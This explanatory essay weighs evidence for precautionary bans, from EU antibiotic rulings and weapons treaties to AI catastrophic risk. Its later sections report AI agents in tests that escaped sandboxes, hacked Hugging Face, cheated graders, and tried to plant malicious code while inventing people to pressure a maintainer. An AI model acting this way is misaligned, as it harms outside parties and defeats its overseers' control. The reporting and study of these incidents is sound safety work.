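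AI could weaken institutions in a similar way. Suppose welfare offices, police forces, employers and banks all adopt systems that make more mistakes than their staff can correct. At first people appeal, and courts correct most of the mistakes. As the appeals pile up, the courts fall years behind and people stop trusting official decisions. Meanwhile, companies sell convincing fake evidence to anyone who wants it. A disputed election that the country could once have survived might then bring down its government. No single system would have caused the collapse, and each might have passed its own cost-benefit analysis.

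Rights and reliability critics can also make a precautionary argument, that the harms they study could combine to cause a collapse. They have already documented wrongful arrests, discriminatory decisions and surveillance, so they need to anticipate only the combined effect. The evidence for the first steps of their argument is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sudden takeover, although nobody has shown that the harms would add up to a collapse. Europe's data protection authorities used similar reasoning when they asked for precaution against facial recognition.

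Ordinary systems could do all this damage, so it isn't a reason to ban superintelligence. It does support banning particular uses of AI that do harm and have little value, even if no single case is catastrophic, and monitoring how institutions cope with AI as a whole. Vredenburgh suggests borrowing from central banks, which since the financial crisis have used stress tests to find out whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. A government could test its benefits system, for instance, by switching off the AI for a week and seeing whether the staff can still pay everyone.

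## How have courts and experience judged bans on anticipated harms?

European courts let governments ban a product before it has hurt anyone, as long as scientists have found real evidence of a danger. Experience with precautions is mixed. A review of 88 alleged false alarms found that only four were in fact false alarms, but economists have traced more than a thousand deaths to a single precaution.

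### An antibiotic in animal feed

For about thirty years, European farmers fed small doses of an antibiotic called virginiamycin to chickens, pigs and calves to make them grow faster. Doctors did not prescribe it, but hospitals were starting to need other drugs in its family, the streptogramins. Some dangerous bacteria had become resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment, and a new streptogramin called Synercid looked like a good last resort. Bacteria that resist one streptogramin can also resist the others. Scientists worried that virginiamycin would breed resistant bacteria in animals, that these bacteria or their genes would reach people, and that Synercid would then fail.

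Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed in January 1998, and the European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. In July the committee concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It had seen no new evidence that resistance passed from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut. It wanted data on how often such transfer happened and was confident that no harm would occur while researchers collected them. Denmark then submitted an experiment in which a resistance gene had moved between bacteria in the guts of live rats, but the committee replied that this added nothing new.

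National ministers, meeting as the Council of the EU, banned virginiamycin anyway in December 1998, along with three other antibiotics. They told the Commission to review the ban by the end of 2000.

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued and asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban until it had decided the case. The court's president refused, partly because Pfizer could still sell the drug outside the EU. He held that public health must take precedence over economic considerations, according to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999).

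At the main hearing, the judges asked Pfizer what evidence would have justified a ban. The company answered that the first infection would have been enough, or the first proof that resistant bacteria from animals had colonised a person or passed on their resistance. This is close to the rule that a ban requires recorded victims. But expert witnesses on both sides explained why such proof might never be found. The bacterium lives on vegetables, fish and almost everything else, so nobody can reliably trace a resistant one in a patient back to a chicken. Nobody can watch two bacteria exchange genes inside a person either.

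On 11 September 2002, the Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer in *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Union Europea* (2002), usually known in English as *Pfizer v Council*. It held that the authorities could impose a ban before the first infection, because having to wait would make the precautionary principle "devoid of purpose" (quoted in Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). But it also held that a ban cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk".

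The judges decided that ministers had made no obvious mistake in thinking virginiamycin might be dangerous, without deciding that it was. The United States and Australia had looked at the same problem and chosen to do more research first. The judges saw nothing wrong with that, since societies may accept different levels of risk. The case therefore shows that EU law permitted a ban before any recorded harm, but not that it required one.

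### The test in six steps

A government that wants to defend such a ban in the EU's courts has to get through six steps:

1. Politicians decide how much risk is too much. They may take into account how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be, but they may not insist on zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product is perfectly safe.
2. Independent scientists assess the risk as thoroughly as the time and the data allow.
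3. Their evidence has to go beyond conjecture, though it need not be conclusive.
4. If the authorities depart from the experts' advice, they explain why, with reasons at least as scientific as the advice.
5. The ban has to be proportionate. It must suit its purpose, no milder measure may work as well, and the burden must not be excessive.
6. Judges then check for clear errors, without deciding which scientists are right.

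The fourth step mattered most in Pfizer's case, because ministers had overruled their own committee. The court upheld their decision because they had used parts of the committee's analysis and relied on other science, including reports from the World Health Organization, the Dutch health council and a committee of the House of Lords. The judges noted that expert advisers have scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy, so politicians must make the final decision. Segnana approves of this division of labour. A minister may reject the experts' conclusion but must give reasons that a court can examine.

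The judges were more lenient in a second case decided the same day. The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. Nobody had asked the committee for an opinion on this drug, but the judges still upheld the ban. They accepted that ministers could reason from what scientists already knew about similar drugs, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release.

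The judges found the ban proportionate partly because farmers could raise animals without virginiamycin and could still use four other antibiotics. Spanish farming groups estimated their members' losses at about €30 million. Pfizer suggested milder measures, such as veterinary supervision or a gradual withdrawal, but the judges thought these would not work because resistance is almost irreversible once it has spread.

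Courts have ruled against some restrictions because the authorities had not done the necessary assessments. In 2001 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled against Norway for keeping out Kellogg's cornflakes with added vitamins and iron. Norway's main reason was that Norwegians did not need the extra nutrients, and it had not properly assessed whether the cereal could harm them. In 2018 the EU's General Court, which had heard Pfizer's case under an earlier name, struck down restrictions on the pesticide fipronil because the European Commission had not assessed the costs and benefits of imposing them.

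### What later evidence showed about virginiamycin

Virginiamycin use on farms did increase resistance in animals' bacteria, the first step in the feared harm. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) tested bacteria from Danish chickens. As farmers used more virginiamycin, the share of one common gut bacterium that resisted it rose from 27% in 1995 to 66% in 1997. After Denmark banned the drug, the share fell to 34% by 2000. An American study by Burney Kieke and colleagues (2006) found that people who handled or ate more poultry were more likely to carry bacteria with a streptogramin resistance gene. This suggests that resistance reaches people, but it does not prove that the gene came from poultry.

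The last link, a patient whom Synercid would fail to cure, was probably rare. Louis Cox and Douglas Popken (2004) estimated that a United States ban on virginiamycin in chickens in 2002 would have prevented about 0.3 deaths nationwide over five years. The estimate comes from a model that leaves out pigs and cattle. Synercid also became less important, which ministers could not have known in 1998, because other drugs against the same infections, such as linezolid, soon reached the market and doctors rarely needed it.

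The ban also cost farmers little. A WHO panel found that ending all use of antibiotic growth promoters cost Danish pig farmers about €1 per pig, or 1% of production costs, and cost poultry farmers almost nothing. The EU banned the remaining growth promoters in 2006.

Ministers were probably right about the mechanism but may have overestimated the harm. The ban looks reasonable mostly because people gave up little for it.

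### The same test applied to AI

No court has applied this test to a ban on superintelligence or on a use of AI that has no recorded victims, and American courts would not use it at all. Suppose, though, that the EU copied the permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill. Suppose it also banned toys that hold conversations with children under six, before anyone had recorded a child harmed by one.

| | Virginiamycin | Superintelligence ban | Invented toy ban |
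|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Failure of a last-resort drug | Extinction or disempowerment | Manipulation of young children |
| Evidence without victims | Resistance in animals, the same gene in patients, transfer in live rats | Theory, trends, tests of related abilities | An experiment in which robots swayed children's answers |
| Milder measures | None that would work, in the judges' view | Licensing, compulsory testing | Design standards, parental controls |
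| What people give up | Slightly cheaper meat | Possibly enormous benefits | One kind of toy |
| Review | Within about two years | None | Whatever legislators choose |

Superintelligence would pass the first step easily, since no harm is more severe or less reversible than extinction. The third step would be much harder. With virginiamycin, scientists had observed most of the links separately, but not the complete chain. Testers have seen AI systems hack and deceive, but nobody has observed a system that could disempower humanity, so the final links depend on argument, which a judge might call conjecture.

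The outcome would depend heavily on who had assessed the risk. If an independent scientific panel had found the danger credible, the judges would probably defer to legislators who agreed. If the panel had called the danger remote, legislators would need an opposing analysis of equal quality, not just an open letter signed by famous people.

A permanent AI ban would have most trouble with proportionality. Licensing might work equally well, and the judges counted it in the Council's favour that the virginiamycin ban was provisional and had a review date. A pause with a review deadline would be easier to defend.

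Banning the toys would sacrifice little, but the evidence for a ban is also weak. The robots in Vollmer and colleagues' study influenced children without harming them, so legislators would need tests showing that real toys can harm children through such influence. They would also need to explain why design standards would not be enough. If they did both, the ban would probably survive a court challenge even if no child had yet been harmed.

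### Blinding lasers and landmines

Governments have also agreed to ban a weapon before soldiers had used it widely. In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. There were unconfirmed reports of earlier use in war, but not of large numbers of blinded soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban, called it the first ban since 1868 on a militarily useful weapon that had not yet reached the battlefield.

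Three kinds of evidence supported the ban on blinding lasers in the absence of victims. Doctors understood the injury well, because the eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina and burns it, and laboratory accidents had already shown the result. At a series of meetings the ICRC held from 1989 to 1991, eye specialists, military experts and lawyers found no effective treatment. The weapons also existed. In 1995 a Chinese state company was selling a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army was developing one for rifles until it cancelled the project that October.

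People therefore had to predict only that armies would use a weapon they were already building, and nobody seriously disputed that it would work. This is stronger evidence of harm than a dangerous ability shown in a test, because accidents had already caused the injury the weapon would cause.

Governments banned anti-personnel landmines only after decades of casualties. By the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross estimated that mines were killing or maiming about 2,000 people a month, many of them civilians, and often years after the fighting had ended. In December 1997, the governments of 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that forbids them to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines and requires them to destroy the ones they have.

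The treaty on landmines goes much further than the protocol on blinding lasers. The protocol forbids armies to use these lasers and governments to transfer them, but it does not forbid developing or owning them. It also lets armies use other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. In the terms used for AI, the protocol is closer to a use ban, while the landmine treaty also forbids possession, as a capability prohibition would. Advocates of a superintelligence ban can cite the protocol as proof that governments will act before there are victims, but it is much narrower than a ban on building the technology.

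The laser protocol's effect is also hard to judge. Armies have not used blinding lasers on a large scale since 1995, but perhaps they would not have found them very useful anyway. The landmine treaty has a clearer record, because reported casualties fell sharply in the decade after governments signed it, though wars also ended in several heavily mined countries in that time.

Some countries have stayed out of the landmine ban or decided to leave it, despite the long record of victims. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave. They feared an invasion and judged that this anticipated harm outweighed the documented harm from landmines.

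### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often warn that it will produce many *regulatory false positives*, restrictions against risks that later evidence shows did not exist. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups to find such cases. They collected 88 that someone had called false alarms, then checked each against the findings of international scientific bodies, national agencies or, if there were none, published studies.

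A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that it did not exist. On the scale they used, that means a confidence of 67% or more. Their table sorts the cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
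| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false positives began in January 1976 at Fort Dix, an American army base. Twelve soldiers fell ill with a new flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in one of every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients. That rate implies 200 to 400 cases, compared with the fewer than 40 that would normally occur in a group that size. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost over $200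 million.

One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign of an epidemic appeared. Officials rejected the idea because distributing the doses would take too long. In hindsight, storing the vaccine would have avoided most of the harm, but Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

The other three did less damage. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the cancer did not apply to humans. American regulators also held back the use of radiation to kill germs in food, though later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the corn harvest again, so it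 had farmers plant extra corn. The fungus did far less damage than it had the year before.

Only the restriction on food irradiation resembles a ban. The other cases were a vaccination campaign, a label and a planting decision. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often bans turn out to be mistakes.

### Does the count of four hold up?

The 32 unsettled cases matter most. They cannot count as false alarms, because nobody has shown that the danger was absent, but they cannot count as successes either. If all of them proved to be false alarms, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5% to 41% of the list. The true figure is probably much closer to the bottom of that range, since regulators never restricted some of these products, but the study does not show how close.

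Some of these cases may never be settled, because showing that something is harmless usually takes far more evidence than showing that it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had at that time classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Researchers who require high confidence in safety before calling a case a false positive will therefore find few, even if there are many.

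The standard for a real risk is much easier to meet. Acid rain qualifies because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, though most American forests showed no known harm. That damage refutes the claim that acid rain was a myth, but it doesn't show that every rule against it was worth the money. The study would never count a regulation as a false alarm if it addressed a real danger, even if the regulation did more harm than good.

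Most of the 88 cases came from a few critics of regulation, who presumably picked examples they thought were convincing, so if only four of the 88 hold up, the critics have exaggerated. But the cases are not a random sample of precautionary rules, so nobody can use them to estimate how often precaution goes wrong. They also omit products that nobody invented because the rules discouraged them.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", which are failures to act on early warnings that proved correct. Some of those failures were terrible. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. However, Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for European Environment Agency reports whose purpose was to collect such failures. Comparing a strictly filtered list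 of false positives with a deliberately gathered list of false negatives does not show which mistake is more common.

### When precaution kills

Economists have measured the harm caused by some precautions without assessing whether the danger was real. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied Japan's response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear plants and replaced their output with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Households used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather because they heated their homes less.

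By one estimate, the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which contain 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country had the same death rate from the higher prices, the total would be about 4,600. By comparison, officials attributed one death to radiation from the accident and 1,232 to the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

The shutdown may still have been justified, because it may have prevented another accident, which the comparison does not count. It also followed a real disaster, so the harm was not purely anticipated. But the deaths show why a government cannot assume that stopping a technology is safe. The people who died of cold are also statistical victims, so a record of harm could easily omit them.

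Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) compared the costs and benefits of Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants. They estimated that replacing nuclear power, mainly with coal, caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and cost society about $12 billion a year. They found that even high estimates of the benefits, from fewer accidents and less radioactive waste, were much smaller than that cost.

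A third example is Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies vitamin A, which many poor children lack. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because the rice was delayed by ten years. This estimate is less secure than the other two because it assumes that farmers would have grown the rice and families would have eaten it. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice still had technical problems and was not ready for farmers, so opponents could not be responsible for all of the delay.

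Hansen and Tickner's method would not classify any of these as a false positive. They put nuclear power among the cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and genetically modified organisms among the unsettled ones. Their study and the economists' can both be right, because regulators may seldom act against imaginary dangers and still sometimes choose a remedy that does more harm than the danger it addresses.

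### How much of this applies to AI?

People survived every case in these records. Ministers could have allowed virginiamycin again, and Americans stopped the vaccinations within months. No study of past technologies could include one that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to do the study. The small number of disasters in the record is therefore weak evidence that AI will not cause one, and the record cannot show how far people should go to prevent an irreparable loss.

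People also had substitutes for most of what regulators restricted. Farmers had other antibiotics, food companies could improve hygiene, and armies had other weapons. Where the substitute was worse, as when Germany replaced nuclear power with coal, people died as a result. A use ban on nudification or talking toys resembles the antibiotic restrictions, because people can easily do without either product. A ban on advanced AI in general might resemble the nuclear shutdowns if hospitals and laboratories had come to depend on the technology.

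Virginiamycin also stayed the same molecule for thirty years, so a study from 1998 was still about the same drug in 2002. AI companies replace their models within months. An expert committee that took two years to assess a model might report on one that people no longer used. This makes the EU's demand for a thorough assessment harder to meet and a fixed review date more valuable.

The most important difference is what people can learn after a ban. When Denmark banned virginiamycin, scientists could measure resistant bacteria in chickens before and after, and compare Denmark with countries that had not acted. Governments could study many bans on particular uses of AI in the same way, because some countries will adopt them earlier than others. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would offer no such comparison. If nothing terrible happened, supporters and opponents would have no way to settle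 whether the ban had worked or there had never been any danger.

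## What evidence do catastrophic-risk advocates offer when there are no victims?

Superintelligence has no known victims, so catastrophic-risk advocates rely on incidents with weaker systems, experiments, measurements of AI progress, theory and forecasts. This evidence shows that today's AI agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, and that AI is probably speeding up AI research. It is much weaker evidence that a more powerful system would kill or permanently disempower everyone.

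### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking because it was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both. They searched for the answers to their hacking puzzles, ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research network.

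In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account, which traces the incident partly to puzzles that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles in the test, and 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the answer to their puzzle by cheating, but they wrongly believed the automatic grader would require more. Some therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although the extra work could not have improved their scores. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still saw it as a way to reach the goal, while others refused to take part.

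Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, but one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what those messages meant.

### Was control failing, or did the system do its job?

Sanders and Casar cited the incident three weeks before they introduced their bill. Sanders's office described AI "escaping human control" and stepping outside its intended functions, and Sanders said companies were losing control of their technology almost daily.

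Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, had drawn the opposite conclusion in Persuasion the day after OpenAI's first statement. He argued that OpenAI disabled the safeguards and asked for an advanced attack, and that the program carried one out and reported its results without using its freedom to pursue goals of its own. Kaplan thinks people are at fault if they give an AI a terrible task and the means to complete it.

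He is right that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make it more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. The company also had a monitoring system that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but had not connected it to these tests.

However, Kaplan wrote before the August findings, which make it hard to maintain that the program merely did its job. OpenAI concluded that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". If a locksmith were asked to open a practice safe and burgled the manufacturer's office to find the combination, she would still be trying to open the safe, but in a way her employer never agreed to.

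Kaplan's article contains another possible reply, that a program that departs from its maker's intentions has a bug rather than a will of its own. But supporters of a ban do not need to show that AI has a will. The agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them, but that did not make the company whose servers they entered any better off.

The sponsors were right that control failed in this case, but the incident does not show that companies cannot regain it. Better monitoring might have prevented the failure. The sponsors also claimed that no leading company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promise to halt development if safeguards fell behind. But eight days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had paused some training of its newest models and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

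### Claude and the software project

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran the test 122 times. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted.

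In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, to which anyone may propose changes. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, and its investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

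Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked because it thought the people were part of the exercise. They placed it in simulated copies of the original challenge. It often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

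Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. Otherwise, that reasoning could excuse almost any failure in a test. But some models may behave better when they know people could get hurt, and a test would then exaggerate the danger.

### Documented harm, near miss or test result?

The Hugging Face intrusion caused limited, documented harm. The company lost control of some of its servers and some private data, but OpenAI reported no physical injuries and said the incident had not affected its own customers' data. The attack on the software project was a near miss. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. A less careful reviewer might have passed the malicious code on to everyone who used the software.

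As evidence about extinction, both incidents are test results showing that AI agents can get into other people's systems, cooperate and deceive, sometimes without being asked. Neither group of agents came close to overpowering a society. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently, nevertheless called it a major warning shot and feared that it might be the last. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". The attack cannot establish whether something worse will follow, because that depends on how quickly AI improves and how well developers respond.

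METR foresaw something like this. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study, published in the months before the incidents, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. The events at OpenAI came close to that description, although OpenAI had started the agents itself. A successful forecast like this is a good reason to take such assessments seriously before anyone is hurt.

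It is much harder to say how often agents behave like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching the records of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. After finding a fourth that this search had missed, it searched a far larger collection of records. For AISI's test, the table uses a count from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

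| Records searched | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's hacking tests with possible internet access | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's records of many kinds | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

An advocate could quote the first rate and a sceptic the last, and both would be reporting real data. The last is low partly because most of those records came from work in which Claude had no opportunity to attack anybody. The first comes from an unusually tempting test, and its 43 runs were not independent, since some agents found and used messages left by earlier ones. AISI also counted actions that were less serious than those Anthropic counted. None of the three rates applies to ordinary users, because the models they use have filters.

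But a low rate in ordinary use would not justify dismissing the problem. Suppose an agent with all its safeguards attacks an outsider once in ten million tasks. If companies give such agents a hundred million tasks a day, outsiders will face ten attacks a day. AISI (2026) argues that such failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.

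### Can a chatbot help a novice do dangerous biology?

When Sanders and Casar announced their plan, they also warned that AI could help someone make a biological weapon that might kill tens of millions. They pointed out that people had recently used AI to create new viruses. In the best-known study of this kind, Samuel King and colleagues (2025) used AI to design about 300 viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. This shows what skilled biologists can do with a specialised model, but many advocates worry more about people without training, because there are far more of them.

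Written tests suggested that chatbots might help such people a great deal. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues asked difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists answered 22% of questions in their own areas of expertise correctly, while OpenAI's best model at the time scored 44% on the test.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) then examined what people could do with such help. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with help from AI models or with only the internet. The core tasks resembled some of the work involved in making a virus.

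About 5% of the people with AI completed the whole core set, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. People with AI did slightly better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

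The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It does not rule out a smaller effect, since the upper end of that range would more than double a novice's chance of success. So few people in either group completed the core set that the main comparison could have missed a real difference. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might make better use of the same advice.

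The trial by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. A later model might notice a novice's mistake sooner or explain a step more clearly, but it cannot supply the steady hands and practice the novice still needs. Only a new trial could show how much has changed, and companies had already released better models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results, about six months after the experiment. Advocates can fairly object to anyone who cites the trial as proof that AI is safe now, but they would need their own evidence to claim that later models have made the danger serious.

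### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Advocates argue that legislators might not act in time, partly because AI helps to build better AI. The best outside evidence for this is METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Reason, the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR reached the estimate. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's earlier pace was 1 and its present pace is 2, its pace without the extra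 help from AI would be about 1.2.

The figure of two is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Most of the tests also had clear right answers, so progress on less clear-cut work may have been slower.

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. Critics who want claims that outsiders can test have good reason to be dissatisfied. Still, an account by an independent group that saw the evidence and listed what it had to leave out deserves more trust than a company's account of itself.

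Cotra thinks the study is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, more important than the Hugging Face attack. She argues that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to get much more than twice as much work done.

Cotra reasons that AI improves because companies use more computing power and find more efficient methods. If the two had contributed equally and only the methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding new methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, so to triple the rate without more computing power, researchers would have to do nine times as much work. She allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten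 times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

The same calculation for the rest of METR's range gives very different results. The table assumes that computing power and methods had contributed equally, that AI caused all of the acceleration and that ideas have not become harder to find.

| Overall progress | Improvement in methods | Researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as much |
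| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

METR's data are compatible with AI making researchers anywhere from 1.4 times as productive, which would make it a good tool, to 23 times as productive, which would mean it was doing most of the research. The middle of that range is more likely than the ends.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Kaplan doubts that this can continue indefinitely. A programmer might cut a web page's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but can't cut it below zero. Kaplan is surely right that there is a limit, but it could be far above human ability. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

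METR's estimate therefore supports the claim that AI could outpace legislators, but it does not show that the resulting systems would be uncontrollable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, while finding it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

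### Did the theory predict what happened?

Advocates had theoretical reasons to expect trouble long before anyone could test them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach that goal. A system whose only goal was to win at chess could play better with more computers and could not play at all if it were switched off.

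The events at OpenAI match the first part of this prediction. Some agents stopped working on their own puzzles and began collecting passwords, access and information that might help the whole group. The events give less support to the second part. OpenAI's August account gives no example of agents resisting shutdown, and one message that Sanders and Casar quote even called "sacrifice" rational.

OpenAI has a more ordinary explanation. It thinks its training may have rewarded earlier cheating, and that agents it had trained to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they should have done alone. If training caused the behaviour, better training might remove it. Omohundro's argument implies that the incentive to behave this way would return whenever a system became capable enough to benefit. One incident cannot show which explanation is right, but Omohundro's argument at least described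 in advance a kind of behaviour that people have now seen.

### Surveys and probabilities of extinction

Advocates often quote experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group's median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A second group's median estimate was a 10% chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The answers evidently depended on the wording of the question.

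In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues reported a larger disagreement between participants in a forecasting tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections, gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but hardly changed each other's minds. In the invented example where a ban was worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 1%, the ban would be justified on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

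In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of estimating the probability of existential risk from AI and conclude that governments should not rely on any of these estimates.

There are no past cases of extinction by AI from which to estimate its likelihood, as insurers do with car crashes, and people disagree about which other events are similar enough to count. Nor does anyone have a well-tested theory of how AI would develop and how societies would respond, like the one astronomers use to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. A person's judgement can still be worth following if they have a good record, as many weather forecasters do, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build up a record on rare and unprecedented disasters.

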